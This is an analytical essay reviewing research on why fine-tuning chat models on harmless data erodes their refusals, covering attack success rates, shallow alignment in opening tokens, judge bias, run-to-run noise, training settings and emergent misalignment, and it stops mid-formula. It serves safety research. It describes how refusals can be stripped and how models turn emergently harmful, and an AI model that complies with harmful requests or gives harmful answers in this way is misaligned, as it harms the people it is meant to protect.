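# Which properties of fine-tuning data cause safety regressions, and how to tell

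## Why fine-tuning removes refusals and what counts as a cause

Companies train chat models to refuse certain requests before releasing them. A model asked how to break into a house, for example, replies with something like "I cannot fulfill your request." Developers add these refusals late in training, after the model has learned language and general knowledge from a very large body of text.

Many users then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a firm's support chats or a few thousand maths problems. They do this to improve its performance on one task, but afterwards the model sometimes answers harmful requests it used to refuse. Researchers call this a safety regression. To measure it, they give the model a fixed list of harmful requests and calculate the share it answers, known as the attack success rate (ASR). The term comes from security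 research, but people use it even when nobody is attacking the model. *DataRx* (2026), a paper on sampling data for safer fine-tuning, measures the regression as ASR after fine-tuning minus ASR before.

An attack success rate (ASR) is hard to interpret without knowing how replies were judged. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counts a reply as a success if it contains no refusal phrase, so a rambling non-answer scores the same as usable instructions. It also uses a language model to grade the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5. Other teams use the same kind of scale and count only replies graded 5 as successes.

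### Harmless data, fewer refusals

This line of work goes back to 2023, when Qi, Zeng and colleagues published *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. Each run made one pass over the data. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests, thirty for each of eleven uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded the replies, and only those with the top grade of 5 counted as harmful.

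Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the rate of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2. Fine-tuning on Dolly raised it from 4.5% to 23.9% and from 0.6% to 12.1%, respectively. The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. Qi and colleagues used the same prompt before and after training, so it cannot account for the rise. Deliberately fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten explicitly harmful examples raised its rate much further, to 88.8%, but people who fine-tune on Alpaca have no reason to expect any rise.

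Those models are long out of date, but the effect also appears in newer ones. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on the same two collections. They ran every combination of model and collection five times, each with a different seed (the random number that fixes initialisation and data order). Harmfulness rose substantially in every case. *DataRx* disputes an earlier conclusion that well-meaning users are unlikely to end up with a harmful model through task-specific fine-tuning, and points to the learning rate as one reason for the disagreement.

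Fine-tuning on ordinary examples does not always have this effect. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama and Qwen models on a thousand ordinary examples from a cleaned edition of Alpaca, the average grade on one standard set of harmful requests stayed between 1.00 and 1.13, where 1 is a clear refusal. It is hard to say whether this contradicts Fraser and colleagues, who used 14,624 examples, another edition of the data, mostly different models and a different judge. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and finding out which would require changing one at a time while keeping the others fixed.

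### Refusals and the first few tokens

The most influential explanation for why fine-tuning on harmless instructions undoes refusals concerns the opening of the answer. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that refusal training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens and barely changes the rest of the answer.

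In their experiments, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of Llama-2, which has had no refusal training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests. That fell to 16.4% when the team forced its replies to begin with "I cannot", and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". A model trained only to continue text will usually continue a refusal that has already begun, so developers can get most of the safety they measure by making a few opening words more likely.

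The team checked whether real safety training works this way by comparing the chat model with its base version at each token position of harmful answers. The KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a reason for the pattern. In ordinary training, the push on the correct token's score is proportional to one minus the probability the model already gives that token, so it is 0.9 at a probability of 0.1 but only 0.01 at 0.99. Once a refusal has started, even the base model predicts the next words easily, so training on the later positions changes it little. Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this. If the probability of each late token exceeds 1 − ε, the gradient of the model's predictions there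 is at most a constant times √(2ε). The probabilities they measure are less extreme than the theorem assumes, and they treat about one half as high for an exact token in open-ended language, so the concentration on early tokens is a matter of degree. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also traces the pattern to gradients that concentrate on early positions.

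Extending this explanation to harmless data is more speculative. Chat models tend to open ordinary answers with a stock phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while examples in a task dataset usually start directly with the summary or the database query. The model being fine-tuned assigns those opening tokens low probability, so they produce large gradients at the same positions where it either refuses or complies. Qi and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that the change to ordinary openings also affects refusal openings. The timing offers some support. On Samsum, a dataset of dialogue summaries, the ASR of Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 1.5% to 22.1% within the first ten training steps and reached only 25.5% after a full run of more than 600 steps.

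A better test is to interfere with the supposed mechanism. Qi and colleagues changed the training objective to penalise movement away from the original model, strongly on the first five tokens and weakly afterwards. Over three runs of fine-tuning Llama-2 on Samsum, ASR averaged 23.4% with the standard objective and 3.2% with the penalty. The penalty reduced summary quality only slightly, from 51.7 to 50.1 on the usual score. This is good evidence that fine-tuning damages Llama-2's safety through changes to the opening tokens. In the same experiments, Gemma-1.1-7B barely regressed on Samsum even without the penalty, going from 1.8% to 2.0%. However, the team trained Gemma at a lower learning rate, which might explain the smaller regression, so the result doesn't establish that Gemma's refusals are sturdier.

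This account may not apply to every model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, describes the supporting evidence as compatible with shallow alignment "in selected models and settings". How shallow the alignment is also depends on how developers train refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that safety training in a staged order raised the suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0 on its measure, averaged over the models tested. A model trained this way may well respond differently to the same fine-tuning data.

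An older alternative explanation is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network learning a new task overwrites weights that served an earlier one. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats refusal as the earlier task. In its experiments, fine-tuning on harmless maths, sentiment and code data raised ASR, and standard remedies for forgetting reduced the increase. The most effective remedy replays stored harmful prompts during fine-tuning and trains the model to match its original outputs on them. This would help under either explanation, since it also restores the refusal openings. The two explanations may be compatible, if the model mainly forgets how to begin a refusal.

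### What would count as a cause

Suppose somebody says that short answers in the training data cause refusals to disappear. The useful reading of this claim is about an intervention. Take a dataset, change the length of its answers and nothing else, train once on each version, and compare:

effect of the property = average ASR with the property changed − average ASR with the property as it was

Both averages cover several seeds and use the same starting model, training settings, test requests and judge. A property causes the regression, for that model and setting, to the extent that the two averages differ.

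Fraser and colleagues ran a similar comparison. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on questions from Alpaca and Dolly, but replaced the original answers with the model's own. Harmfulness was far lower than after training on the original answers. So something about the answers matters, and the questions and the process of fine-tuning are not enough to cause the damage. The experiment doesn't show which property of the answers is responsible, because the new answers differed from the old in wording, length, layout and opening all at once.

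Wang and colleagues came closer to isolating one property by holding the answers fixed and changing only the arrangement of the instructions. Two versions that the original model refused at similar rates (91% and 94%) led to ASRs of 69% and 5% after training. With one seed per version, a gap of a few points would be uninformative, but this one is too large to dismiss. In other versions, rearranging the instructions also changed how often the original model refused them, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed to the arrangement an effect that might have come from the initial refusals.

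Most datasets contain the same trap from the start, because nobody designed them as experiments. A made-up example shows the problem. A team has two datasets, one from a rowdy web forum and one from paid writers, and it fine-tunes the same model on each:

| | Toxic answers | Clean answers |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers | ASR 30% | no data |
| Long answers | no data | ASR 10% |

Short answers and toxic answers are both associated with a higher ASR. Length could plausibly matter because opening tokens make up a larger part of a short answer, and toxicity could matter because toxic text is the kind of text the model learned to avoid. The table gives no evidence for one explanation over the other.

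Suppose only toxicity raises ASR. Length would still correlate with ASR, because the forum supplied answers that were both short and toxic. The data source would then be a confounder, which is something that affects both the property under study and the outcome, so that they correlate without one causing the other. Here the source affects length directly and ASR through toxicity. If the team could compare short and long answers that were equally toxic, the false effect of length would disappear.

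The effects of length and toxicity cannot be separated here because the table lacks overlap. Overlap means that each value of a property occurs with each value of the others, and this table has no short clean answers and no long toxic ones. More forum posts of the same kind would not help. The team needs answers of at least one missing kind, and it may have to write them.

A regression runs into the same wall. Fit the model

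ASR = a + b × short + c × toxic

where "short" and "toxic" are each 1 or 0. The data give a = 10 and b + c = 20 and nothing more. Length could add twenty points and toxicity none, or the other way round, or length could add fifty while toxicity takes thirty away. All of these fit perfectly. Collinearity is the name for properties that move together so closely that a regression cannot tell their effects apart. In this table it is complete. Real data usually have a few stray examples in the thin cells, and then the software does return separate numbers for b and c, only with very wide errors. With two properties whose correlation is r, the variance of each estimated effect grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r²). At a correlation of 0.9 the factor is about 5, and at 0.99 it is about 50.

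Filling one of the two empty cells helps a lot. If short clean answers gave an ASR of 10%, length would have no effect among clean answers, and toxicity would account for the twenty-point difference among short ones. We would still need to fill the last cell to learn whether toxicity does as much harm in long answers.

### Which examples, which property, which change in the model

Papers on this subject often say they have found what causes the regression when they have answered quite different questions.

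One question is which examples matter. *DataShield* (2026) scores every example in Alpaca and Dolly for its likely harm to safety, then tests the scores by fine-tuning models on the selected examples. Fine-tuning on the thousand highest-scored examples raised the attack success rate, in most settings by more than examples chosen by competing methods did. Fine-tuning on the thousand lowest-scored made models safer on several benchmarks than they had been before. The scores may be enough for someone who wants to clean a dataset, but they don't yet explain why the examples are harmful, since a thousand examples picked this way could share a format, a topic, a typical length or all of these.

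Identifying those examples doesn't establish which of their properties causes the safety regression, and that is what someone writing a new dataset most needs to know. Inspecting the high-scored examples can suggest candidates, but confirming one requires the intervention described above, in which we change that property, hold the rest fixed, and train again.

Some explanations concern what changes inside the model, including the first-tokens account and work on where refusal is located in the network. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reviews studies that traced refusal to a single direction in the model's internal activity, tied safety behaviour in Llama models to about fifty attention heads (the components that pass information between tokens), and separated recognising a harmful request from acting on that recognition. Fine-tuning seems to damage mainly the model's ability to act on what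 it recognises. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that harmless training of models that take spoken input suppressed refusal while the detection of harm survived. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found signals of harmfulness inside text models that grew clearer as a harmful answer went on, which suggests that the first few tokens hold the habit of refusing but not everything the model represents about harm.

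Even a complete explanation of how fine-tuning removes refusals would not identify which property of the data is responsible. If the damage comes from changes to the opening tokens of responses, then abrupt openings, an unfamiliar format or an odd tone could each cause it. Likewise, a clean experiment on answer length could show that length matters without showing how.

### Lost refusals and emergent misalignment

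Loss of refusals is easy to confuse with emergent misalignment, another failure after fine-tuning that has attracted at least as much research. Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour on unrelated questions after fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples, typically flawed ones such as insecure code or bad medical advice. An emergently misaligned model may give a harmful answer to an innocent question, whereas a model that has lost its refusals gives harmful help when somebody asks for it.

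The training data often differ too. Fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly, broad collections of ordinary instructions, is enough to weaken refusals, whereas many demonstrations of emergent misalignment use narrow, flawed data. Flawed examples are not strictly necessary, though. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists cases in which researchers produced emergent misalignment with individually innocuous examples, such as aesthetic preferences or facts that hint at a persona. But when the training data were advice, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found emergent misalignment after training on bad advice in several fields and not after training on matching good advice. It also found emergent misalignment in "helpful-only" models, which developers train to comply without refusing, so in those models it can hardly be a loss of refusals.

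Domingues and colleagues measured both refusals and misalignment in the same runs. They fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen flawed datasets. For twelve of these, they also made an interventional comparison by training a control on the same prompts with good answers, using the same settings and seed. The controls showed almost no misalignment. After training on the flawed data, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-4B refused slightly more often than before, by 2.5 and 3.8 percentage points, but their misalignment rose by about 0.22 on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible behaviour. In Ministral-3-14B, the worst affected model, refusals fell by 6.3 points and misalignment rose by 0.565. Fewer refusals and more misalignment can therefore occur together, but a change in one doesn't reliably predict a change in the other.

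Studies disagree on how common emergent misalignment is and whether it depends on model size. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, and reported that it increases with model size. Domingues and colleagues saw clear shifts in most of their models and no clear relation to size, though their largest model had 70 billion parameters.

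The distinction matters because much of the evidence that traces harm to single training examples concerns emergent misalignment. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) shows by retraining that some examples of bad advice contribute much more to emergent misalignment than others, and finds that an example's length is not very predictive of its contribution. This does not show that length is harmless, because all the training examples were bad advice and the outcome was not lost refusals. *Concept Influence* (2026) also begins its tests with emergent misalignment, measured as "evil" and sycophantic traits.

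*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant. It first checks its scores on emergent misalignment, then uses them to remove suspect examples from a large general instruction dataset. But the second experiment measures safety by resistance to GCG, an attack that appends a computer-optimised string to a harmful request, and a model can refuse every plain harmful request yet comply when such a string is added. *DataShield* tests its selections on standard sets of harmful requests, so its results are easier to apply to lost refusals.

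## Measurement noise and training settings

ASR can rise after fine-tuning for reasons that have little to do with the training data. The judge may count useless replies as harmful, one training run may differ from the next by chance, and the learning rate may do more damage than the examples. If any of these varies along with a property of the data, its effect will look like an effect of that property.

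### Keyword matching and judge models

Researchers score replies either by searching them for refusal phrases or by asking a second language model, the judge, to grade them. He, Xia and Henderson (2024) used both methods in *What is in Your Safe Data?*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on several sets of examples. For some sets, they picked harmless examples whose gradients or internal representations in the model resembled those of harmful ones. They then collected the model's replies to 520 harmful instructions. GPT-3.5 graded each reply from 1 to 5, giving lower grades to repetitive or vague replies, and only a 5 counted as a success.

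| Fine-tuning data | ASR by judge | ASR by keywords | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.2% | 0.2 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 13.0% | 18.7% | 5.7 |
| All of Alpaca | 34.6% | 43.6% | 9.0 |
| 100 Alpaca examples picked by gradient | 66.5% | 95.8% | 29.3 |
| 100 Alpaca examples picked by representation | 71.0% | 94.6% | 23.6 |
| 100 explicitly harmful examples | 65.8% | 95.3% | 29.5 |

The gap between judge and keyword scores ranges from almost nothing to nearly 30 points, so it doesn't cancel out when we compare two datasets, and it can change the conclusion. The harmless examples picked by representation did somewhat more damage than the explicitly harmful ones by the judge's scores, but the two sets were about equal by keyword scoring because both had nearly reached the maximum.

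The gap between the judge and keyword scores doesn't simply grow with the damage either. When He and colleagues fine-tuned the larger Llama-2-13B-Chat on 100 random Dolly examples, ASR was 19.7% by judge and 46.3% by keywords. With Dolly examples picked by gradient, it was 64.3% and 74.3%. So the picked examples look 45 points worse than random ones by judge and 28 points worse by keywords.

Some replies neither refuse nor fully help, and very short ones are the extreme case. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on datasets including one of multiple-choice science questions with single-letter answers. Some of the models then answered harmful requests with a single letter too. Someone who asks how to make a weapon and gets "C" has learned nothing, but keyword matching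 would count the reply as compliance because it contains no refusal phrase.

A judge model doesn't necessarily fix this. The team used Llama Guard, a classifier that Meta trained to label replies as safe or unsafe, and it marked many of the one-letter replies unsafe. In the most accurate checkpoints, measured harmfulness after the multiple-choice training rose from 27.0% to 48.7% in Qwen-3-4B and from 6.8% to 35.8% in Qwen-3-8B, but only from 5.1% to 6.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. A good part of the rise in the Qwen models seems to come from the classifier's response to text unlike anything in its training, rather than from short answers destroying refusals.

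We can write the problem as

measured ASR = share of harmful replies + f × share of useless replies

where f is the fraction of useless replies that the judge wrongly counts, assuming that it gets the other replies right. Suppose two datasets each leave a model that gives real help with 10% of harmful requests, but one of them also makes it answer another 40% with a stray letter. Keyword matching has an f of 1 for such replies, so it reports 50% for one model and 10% for the other. An error like this is much worse than random noise for a study of answer length, because more runs won't average it away. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable another language model finds the text, since high values help to flag incoherent replies. It also seems sensible to have people check a sample of replies from each of the models in the comparison.

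Longer replies can also lack the harmful content requested. Fraser and colleagues describe a request for insults to use on a mother-in-law at Easter dinner. A fine-tuned Llama model replied with one sentence predicting that the economy would be a disaster, while a fine-tuned Mistral model produced a list of abuse. The evaluator that comes with their benchmark counted both as compliance. A separate toxicity classifier scored the first reply 0.04 and the second 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1.

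Compliance and harmfulness can move in opposite directions. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on Alpaca, harmfulness often fell between the first and fifth pass over the data while compliance rose. Safety results also depend on the choice of test requests. Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on grade-school maths problems was safer than the original model on one benchmark and less safe on another, although the same judge scored both.

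Scoring the same replies in several ways is the most direct test of how much the scoring matters. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) did this for emergent misalignment in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences and had a judge model rate its replies from 0 to 100 for alignment. Between 3.7% and 12.9% of the coherent replies counted as misaligned, depending on the judge model and on whether a score exactly at the cut-off was included. For another model, fine-tuned on legal data, changing only the cut-off rule from "below 30" to "30 or below" raised the rate from 26.9% to 42.0%, because judge models tend to give round scores and many replies score exactly 30. When the team averaged over the probabilities that the judge gave to different scores, the rate was 32.7% under both rules.

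Gupta and colleagues also object to the wording of a widely used judge prompt, which describes the person asking as "worried it might be harmful for humans". This may bias the judge towards finding harm. Their percentages don't apply to lost refusals, but studies of refusals use the same kind of judge and cut-off, so it's reasonable to expect similar problems.

### Variation between runs

Even with a fixed judge, repeating an experiment gives a different score. Fraser and colleagues separated some of the reasons by testing 150 fine-tuned checkpoints on 440 harmful requests. One reason is that models usually choose each token at random from their predicted probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often they choose unlikely tokens. At a temperature of 0.7, five tests of the same model gave five different scores, and the spread was generally wider for fine-tuned models than for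 the originals. When asked twice for something cruel to write about Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama model responded first with a reprimand and then with a xenophobic rant.

Results also vary with the seed. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B complied with 73% to 82% of requests across five seeds after four passes over Dolly, though sampling also contributed to this spread. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased average compliance for the Llama models, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a team with one run at each temperature could have concluded the opposite. The temperature change had no clear effect on Mistral.

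He et al. avoided sampling noise by always choosing the most likely token, and they report that sampling would have added only about two points of variation. This makes experiments more repeatable but misses harmful replies that a model gives only some of the time, which ordinary users will encounter.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Gupta and colleagues want researchers to justify the number of runs by the size of the effect they claim. The calculation is short. To compare two versions of a dataset, the number of training runs needed for each version is roughly

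n = 2σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of ASR between runs and δ is the difference we want to detect. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the versions don't differ, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ.

For 100 random Alpaca examples, the judged ASR of 13.0% in the table had a standard deviation of 8.6 points over five runs. At that level of noise, detecting a 5-point difference would take 2 × 8.6² × 2.8² / 5², or about 47 runs per version. A 10-point difference would take about 12 runs per version, and a 20-point difference would take three. Three is too few in practice, because the formula assumes the standard deviation is known, and a team would have to estimate it from those same runs. With three runs per version, the chance of detecting a 20-point difference is under 60%, but five runs per version are enough.

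Fraser and colleagues and He and colleagues also used five runs, which is more than most studies use. With this much noise, five runs per version can reliably detect only differences of about 17 points or more. For example, He and colleagues report 13.0% for random Alpaca examples and 8.2% for random Dolly examples, with a standard deviation of 5.0 for Dolly. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from Dolly being about 6 points higher to Alpaca being about 15 points higher, so we can't tell from this experiment which collection is more harmful.

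The standard deviation of 8.6 points is a rough estimate. It comes from only five runs, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 25 points, and the number of runs needed could be as low as 17 or as high as 380, rather than 47. The estimate also combines variation from the seed and from the choice of examples, since each run used a different seed and a different random draw of 100 examples. When He and colleagues kept the examples fixed and changed only the seed, the standard deviation ranged from 2.0 points for one set to 17.4 for another. A team planning an experiment should probably estimate σ from a few pilot runs on its own data before deciding how many runs to do.

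Testing a single property takes fewer training runs with a paired design. Each pair consists of a draw of 100 examples and a second version with only that property changed. A model is trained on each version, and the process is repeated with new draws. A draw that happens to be harmful will tend to raise ASR in both versions, so much of its effect cancels when one ASR is subtracted from the other. If the two ASRs have a correlation of ρ across draws, the number of pairs needed is the n above multiplied by (1 − ρ). Detecting a 5-point difference takes 24 pairs instead of 47 at a correlation of 0.5, and 10 at 0.8.

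### Training a model on its own answers

A rise in ASR that is far too large to be noise could still come from the process of fine-tuning rather than the data. Fraser and colleagues tried to test this by training Llama-3.2-1B on its own answers, with the same settings as for the original answers and five seeds each. When trained on its own answers to Dolly, the model became slightly safer after one pass but ended slightly less safe than it began. This regression was much smaller than the one caused by the original answers. They conclude that the newness of the content drives the regression, rather than the mechanics of fine-tuning.

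This rules out some explanations, such as damage from compressing the weights to four bits before training. But I think the control is weaker than it looks, because a model has little to learn from its own answers. When a model samples an answer from its own probabilities, the expected gradient of that answer's log-probability is exactly zero. At the start, training on these answers therefore moves the weights randomly rather than in a consistent direction. Training on the original answers does move them in a consistent direction, and so probably much further. Both a harmful property of the content and greater distance from the original model would therefore predict what Fraser and colleagues found.

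Moving a model's weights can make it less safe, regardless of the training data. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, added random noise to the weights of a chat model. As they increased the noise, refusals disappeared while the model's general usefulness was still declining slowly. They also found that fine-tuned models whose weights had moved further tended to have higher ASRs. A better version of the own-answers control would compare models whose weights had moved equally far, perhaps by training longer on the self-generated answers or stopping earlier on the original ones.

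### Learning rate, batch size and number of epochs

Three settings largely determine how far the weights move. The learning rate scales each update, the batch size is the number of examples averaged for each update, and an epoch is one full pass over the data. Qi and colleagues (2023) varied these settings but kept the dataset, Alpaca, fixed. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally led to more harmful replies from Llama-2, but extra epochs did not reliably do so.

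Kim and colleagues argue that poor optimisation choices often cause the regression, more than any unavoidable conflict between safety and new skills. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, tuning the learning rate, batch size and gradient accumulation (adding up gradients over several batches before each update) cut ASR, measured by keyword matching, from 16.0% to 4.6%. The model also scored slightly higher than before on a general instruction-following test. For Alpaca, ASR fell from 18.5% to 8.1%, with a small loss on that test. On the same standard list of harmful instructions, ASR for Qwen2.5-3B fine-tuned on Dolly fell from 63.5% to 13.3%. Keeping a running average of the weights during training, which holds the model closer to its starting weights, brought the Dolly figure for Llama-2 down to 2.7%.

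These are large effects from the same data. Some of the improvement may be luck, since the best of ten equally good settings will on average look about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one. But that could hardly explain Qwen's 50-point improvement. A bigger worry is that the tuned models became less willing to help in general. On harmless requests that resemble attacks, Llama-2's score fell from 80.5% to 74.8% and Qwen's from 88.6% to 80.0%.

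The paper's results also suggest that data matter. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned on ORCA, a collection of instructions with detailed explanatory answers, ASR was 0.0% with 15,000 examples and 0.2% with 50,000, compared with 16.0% for Dolly and 18.5% for Alpaca. The ORCA models also followed instructions better than the Dolly one. Unless fine-tuning on ORCA changed the weights much less, something about its content or form must have protected the refusals. Most plausibly, settings and data interact, so that gentle settings reduce the damage from any dataset and aggressive ones expose differences between datasets that would otherwise be too small to see.

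Models may learn less with gentle settings, which is one reason people don't always choose them. *DataRx* compares learning rates of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁴ on three models. The higher rate greatly increased the safety loss on most tasks but generally improved task accuracy, so a dataset can look safe because the model barely learned it. Mistral, which began with the weakest refusals, lost a lot of safety even at the lower rate. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest choosing the settings by task accuracy and measuring safety afterwards, which at least compares models that somebody might want to use.

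Studies disagree about how the number of epochs affects harmfulness. Fraser and colleagues found that it rose or stayed high over five epochs. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, several of them the same people, found that it usually rose in the first two epochs and then recovered, for reasons they can't yet explain. Learning rate may partly explain the disagreement. Kim and colleagues found that at a high learning rate the attack success rate stayed high however long they trained, whereas at a lower one further epochs reduced it from 15.6% to 8.6%. A study that reports only one checkpoint may rank datasets differently from one that stops two epochs later.

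Commercial services add settings that outsiders can't see. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's interface, its harmfulness fell. They suspect that OpenAI had added its own safety measures, so the result is weak evidence of how training on Dolly or Alpaca affects a model.

### Prompt templates

Fine-tuning data also include a template, the fixed text around each user message, which may contain a system prompt with safety instructions. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on maths, medical and general instruction data under different templates. The training and test templates both strongly affected safety. They recommend fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one when the model is in use, which substantially reduced the rise in unsafe replies.

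Qi and colleagues kept each dataset's system prompt the same throughout, which works for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. But Alpaca and Dolly had different prompts, so differences between their results could come from the prompts as well as the data. To compare the data alone, one would use the same prompt template for both, and ideally repeat the comparison with a second template in case the ranking changes.

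### Dataset size and number of training steps

Size is probably the easiest property of a dataset to measure and one of the hardest to test. The number of updates a model receives is

steps = epochs × examples / batch size

With epochs and batch size fixed, a dataset ten times larger takes ten times as many training steps. If ASR rises, we can't tell whether the extra examples or the extra updates caused it. Fraser and colleagues cut Alpaca down to the size of Dolly for this reason. In the table above, training took 25 steps on the 100 random Alpaca examples (five epochs in batches of 20) and roughly 400 on the full dataset (one epoch in batches of 128), so we can't attribute the rise in judged ASR from 13.0% to 34.6% to the extra data alone.

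Holding the number of steps fixed instead means the model sees each example in the smaller dataset many more times and may start to memorise it. At the same batch size, no single comparison between datasets of different sizes can hold both steps and repetitions fixed. A practical solution is to train at least three versions, for example on 1,000 examples for one epoch, the same 1,000 for ten, and 10,000 for one. The first two differ only in the amount of training. The last two have the same number of steps but differ in the variety of examples and how often each one appears.

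When the number of epochs is fixed, changing the batch size also changes the number of updates. He et al. trained for one epoch on the 100 Alpaca examples that their gradient method ranked as safest. The attack success rate was 7.3% with batches of 20 and 23.5% with batches of 10, but the smaller batches also meant ten updates instead of five.

Equal numbers of examples and steps don't guarantee equal amounts of training, because examples vary in length. Fraser and colleagues' version of Dolly had as many examples as their Alpaca but more text, so one fine-tuning job at OpenAI cost $37.95 for Dolly and $17.42 for Alpaca. In the multiple-choice data, the model learns from one token per answer, compared with dozens or hundreds in an ordinary answer. Matching the number of answer tokens would require more examples or more epochs for the dataset with shorter answers.

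## Correlations across existing datasets

Once a team has fixed its judge and training settings, screening existing datasets is the least expensive way to look for a harmful property. The team measures properties such as average answer length in each dataset, fine-tunes the same model on each one, and checks which properties correlate with a higher attack success rate (ASR). Screening takes only one training run per dataset, and software can measure dozens of properties in minutes.

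The usual statistic is Spearman's rank correlation. The team ranks the n datasets by the property and again by ASR, takes the difference d between each dataset's two ranks, and calculates

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The rank correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Ties need a small correction. Using ranks stops one extreme dataset from dominating the result, but it discards the size of the differences. Two datasets with neighbouring ranks may differ in ASR by half a point or by twenty points.

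### Six datasets and three attacks

*Accidental Vulnerability* (Pandey, Simko and colleagues, 2026) screened six datasets this way, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. One dataset was a benign set of general instructions, three covered engineering, law and cybersecurity, and two, LAT-Harmful and CB-Harmful, were openly harmful sets from research on defences.

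They then attacked each model with GCG and two similar methods, AutoPrompt and PEZ, which all search for tokens that make a model comply with a harmful request. There were 80 requests in five categories. Adding up the successes across categories gives these ASRs:

| Fine-tuning data | GCG | AutoPrompt | PEZ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 21.3% | 21.3% | 18.8% |
| Benign | 16.3% | 23.8% | 21.3% | 20.4% |
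| Engineering | 15.0% | 23.8% | 21.3% | 20.0% |
| Legal | 18.8% | 23.8% | 22.5% | 21.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 18.8% | 23.8% | 22.5% | 21.7% |
| LAT-Harmful | 35.0% | 50.0% | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| CB-Harmful | 56.3% | 70.0% | 58.8% | 61.7% |

The four ordinary datasets have nearly the same average ASR, from 20.0% to 21.7%, a gap of four successes in 240 attempts. All four are within three percentage points of the original model. Differences among them make up less than 1% of the variance in average ASR across the six datasets, and the rest comes from the two harmful datasets.

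The same split between ordinary and harmful datasets appears on 400 plain requests, sent without attack strings. The original model's ASR on these was 17.0%. Training on the ordinary datasets left it between 17.0% and 17.8%, while training on the harmful ones raised it to 57.0% and 62.3%. The team tested Qwen-2.5-7B and Falcon-7B only with PEZ, and in those models the ordinary datasets raised ASR by about one percentage point at most.

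This is reassuring for anyone who fine-tunes Llama-3.1-8B on similar data with similar settings. But it is a problem for the screening, because if ordinary data caused almost no regression, there is almost none for the data's properties to explain.

Pandey and colleagues measured 13 features. Three compare prompts with answers, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The other ten are five properties measured separately in prompts and answers. Lexical diversity here is the type-token ratio, the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words. Their rank correlations with ASR were:

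| Feature | In prompts | In answers |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | −0.246 | 0.714 |
| Toxicity | 0.708 | 0.701 |
| Lexical diversity | 0.613 | −0.714 |
| Positive sentiment | −0.664 | −0.038 |
| Reading difficulty | −0.303 | −0.401 |

The three comparisons between prompts and answers had correlations of 0.038, −0.038 and −0.414. The six correlations the team reports as statistically significant are those for both toxicity measures, both diversity measures, answer length and prompt sentiment. Taken at face value, the results suggest that long, repetitive answers make a model easier to attack.

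### Counting each dataset three times

For answer length, the printed p-value is 0.00087. We can check it with the standard formula

t = ρ × √((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²))

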